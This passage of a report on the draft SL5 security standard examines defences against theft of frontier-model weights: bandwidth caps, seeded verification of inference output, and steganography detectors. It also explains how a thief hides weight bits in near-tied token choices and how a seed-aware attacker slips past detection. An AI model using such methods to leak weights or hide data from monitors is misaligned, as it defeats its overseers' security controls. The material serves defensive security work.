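A limit on each connection fails if a thief uses many connections at once, so the limit must apply to the total. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the model. Extra copies of the model cause the same problem at SL5, because each enclave has its own allowance. If ten enclaves held the same model and an attacker controlled them all, the 93 days would shrink to about nine.

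The defender could keep rearranging the weights, without changing how the model behaves, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. The compression researchers found that a thief could easily undo this for a single layer, though recovering a whole model looked much harder.

A cap cannot be lower than the output legitimate users need. The compression paper assumes that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, about 240,000 bits. At that rate, 1 megabit per second could serve 360,000 people, which is plenty for a company's own staff. A public service with 100 million users would need about 278 megabits per second. A thief who could use that whole allowance would copy out the 1-terabyte model in eight hours.

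A real thief would have to share the connection with customers. In the paper's scenario, the attacker already controls the server, runs 200,000 fake accounts and hides stolen data in a tenth of the bits sent to them. The target has 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. The paper's assumptions give these times:

| What the average user receives each day | Time to steal the full file | Time after 32-fold compression |
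|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | About 16 years | About 6 months |
| The text and one image | About 4 months | Under 4 days |
| The text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | About 6 days | About 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | Under 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The paper also assumes a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day. At that rate, compression would raise the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed from about 0.2 per cent to 83 per cent for the text service. These rough estimates leave out the possibility that a busier thief is easier to notice. Judging by the tests so far, 32-fold compression would also noticeably damage the model.

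Text compresses well too, generally better than weights do, so defenders can compress a model's answers and lower the cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests going further by letting the most capable model answer only very short questions from a weaker model, which writes the full reply. The SL5 draft similarly suggests that the protected model could send out only a high-level plan for an experiment and leave less capable models to carry it out. The company could also remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

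### Finding weights hidden in answers

The SL5 draft requires companies to monitor for steganography, which is hiding data inside an ordinary message, but does not specify how. A compromised server can hide data by choosing between two plausible words, one standing for 0 and the other for 1.

Recent research checks a server's output for hidden data by comparing it with what a trusted machine generates. A language model picks each token partly at random, and a stored number called a seed fixes the random part. A trusted machine with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore pick the same tokens. A mismatch may mean that the server changed a token to carry stolen data.

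Honest servers produce mismatches too, because tiny rounding errors can change the result when two tokens are almost tied. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate the probability that an honest server would pick each token. Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it, because the trusted machine can test every position in one pass. It also needs to check only a random sample of answers. In their tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, a thief trying to avoid detection could use less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic's capacity. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one.

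That result assumes that the checking machine is trustworthy, the logs are reliable, and the weights cannot leak another way, such as through signals hidden in the timing of replies. The checking machine also needs its own copy of the weights, which the company must protect.

Rinberg and colleagues left open how their detector should combine suspicious tokens into an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) set that detector to raise an alarm at the first token it rated dangerous. On four models, it raised a false alarm for nearly every stream of harmless answers and missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seed.

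Their replacement adds up weak evidence across many answers. It gives most weight to mismatches where the two leading tokens were not close, since rounding errors rarely explain those. The method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 per cent, if the traffic and equipment remain similar to those used to set it up. It caught every thief who lacked the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms.

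A thief who knows the seed can find the near-ties and change only those tokens. On one model, the new detector caught such a thief after a median of 85 answers, at a leak of 0.026 bits per token. On another, it detected nothing within 250 answers, at 0.030 bits per token. At that rate, stealing the 144 GB compressed file would take about 38 trillion tokens, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400, or some 30 answers of the length in the test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that such slow leaks still threaten small secrets, even if bulk theft is impractical.

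### Remote users, partners and outside copies

The SL5 network can include a remote office if the office meets the same requirements. Employees there must log in from a Red Zone, so nobody can work on the network from home. Vendors' staff may enter a Red Zone only if a custodian accompanies them and everything they do is logged. External developers receive sensitivity levels, just as employees do.

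The draft has no separate rules for a customer, laboratory or testing institute that wants its own copy of a protected model. Since every system with network access to the weights must be in a Red Zone, such a partner would have to build one and meet the draft's other requirements.

The draft also rules out hosted access over the internet. RAND's version of SL5 exempted models in production from isolation, but the draft prohibits all external connections. An outside evaluator would have to work at the developer's site or connect from another building that meets the standard. Tests that need live internet access, such as some hacking evaluations, could not run at either site.

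Few universities could hold such a copy. A university would need a shielded building, chips with features not yet on the market, and enough custodians to keep two people present whenever anyone is working. The draft does not settle how to screen non-US citizens, on whom many research groups depend. A large university might manage a small Red Zone for remote use of weights kept at the developer's site, but its researchers would still need vetting and would have to get their code signed before it accessed the weights.

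A testing institute faces the same obstacles, although a government institute may more easily get secure premises and vetted staff. A nuclear weapons laboratory is closer to meeting the standard because it already has classified buildings and cleared employees. However, Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer uses chips from a generation before Blackwell, which the draft already describes as inadequate.

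### Proposals for government help

A private company can copy some government security methods but lacks the government's legal powers. Thiergart and colleagues describe their staff rules as the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearances, and doubt that this is enough. A company cannot search government files the way clearance investigators can, and state laws, particularly in California and Illinois, may restrict how closely it monitors employees. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information-sharing agreements or new legislation. Government cooperation could also give companies access to NSA-certified encryption devices and a Pentagon programme for trusted chip manufacturing.

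In 2025, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, proposed a national sprint towards SL5. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the US think tank IFP, argues that the threat extends beyond leading states because AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. If so, a company may need stronger defences even when no major intelligence agency has targeted it.

Banerjee and Aarne address tampering and backdoors rather than stolen weights, and do not set out a path to SL5. Some of their advice would still help. They recommend that the US government:

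- organise exercises in which intelligence agencies attack AI companies' infrastructure and private specialists try to poison frontier models;
- have NIST write voluntary security frameworks for AI systems;
- set up a centre, through the Department of Homeland Security, where developers and security agencies share information about threats;
- hire three programme managers at its advanced research agencies to fund work on detecting subverted models, securing infrastructure and controlling AI systems.

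The exercises would be the most useful for SL5, because they would test a site against people with skills similar to a state's, which self-certification cannot do. None of the four measures would vet a company's employees or pay for a shielded building, so they could not replace the kind of help Thiergart and colleagues describe.

It is also unclear who would coordinate this. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that data centres are not formally classed as critical infrastructure in the United States, so no federal agency is responsible for analysing new risks to them and coordinating with the industry.

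### Cost, speed and feasibility

The draft does not estimate the cost of SL5, which would include more than shielding and guards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that stopping machines to contain an attack wastes expensive computing time, and that monitoring tools that work in an office may not cope with the volume of data in an AI cluster. It also finds that, outside classified work, data-centre standards rarely recommend adequate protection against stray signals, so most operators probably have little experience with it.

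Thiergart and colleagues answer that bold measures are necessary and that engineers can adapt them to the industry's needs. They also argue that waiting would remove the choice, because nobody can add the measures that take longest at short notice. This argument is persuasive for inexpensive early steps, such as choosing a suitable site and telling chip makers what to include, but less so for shielding an entire data centre that may never run at SL5.

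The draft SL5 standard would slow researchers most inside the enclaves, where every change to a program needs testing and a signature. To reduce the delay, it allows quick experiments elsewhere on the network. This helps with work that needs only a model's answers, but much less with studies of its internals, which need the weights.

Training one model across several sites may become impossible. The sites would normally exchange updates almost continuously, and for a trillion-parameter model a full set of updates can be as large as the weights. Sending one full set would take 93 days at a limit of 1 megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying updates between sites on drives once a day, but call the idea speculative and ask for better ones. They are also unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand attack by a leading state, even with two encryption devices.

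Like RAND, the draft SL5 standard claims only that SL5 could plausibly stop a leading state's top-priority operations. It says its requirements will be reconsidered if new evidence emerges.

The draft's timetable may be too slow for the company it is meant for. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be one or two years from building its successor by itself. The draft's own target is 2028 or 2029. The task force's host organisation thinks AI is likely to automate research before anyone reaches SL5 unless there is a change of course, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

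The institute also states that current best practice at frontier AI companies does not reach SL5. Published company policies are consistent with this, since the strongest protection that Anthropic recommends or Google DeepMind targets is roughly SL4. A company's claim to meet SL5 today would be hard to believe, because the chips that the draft requires are not yet available and there is no finished standard to check the claim against.
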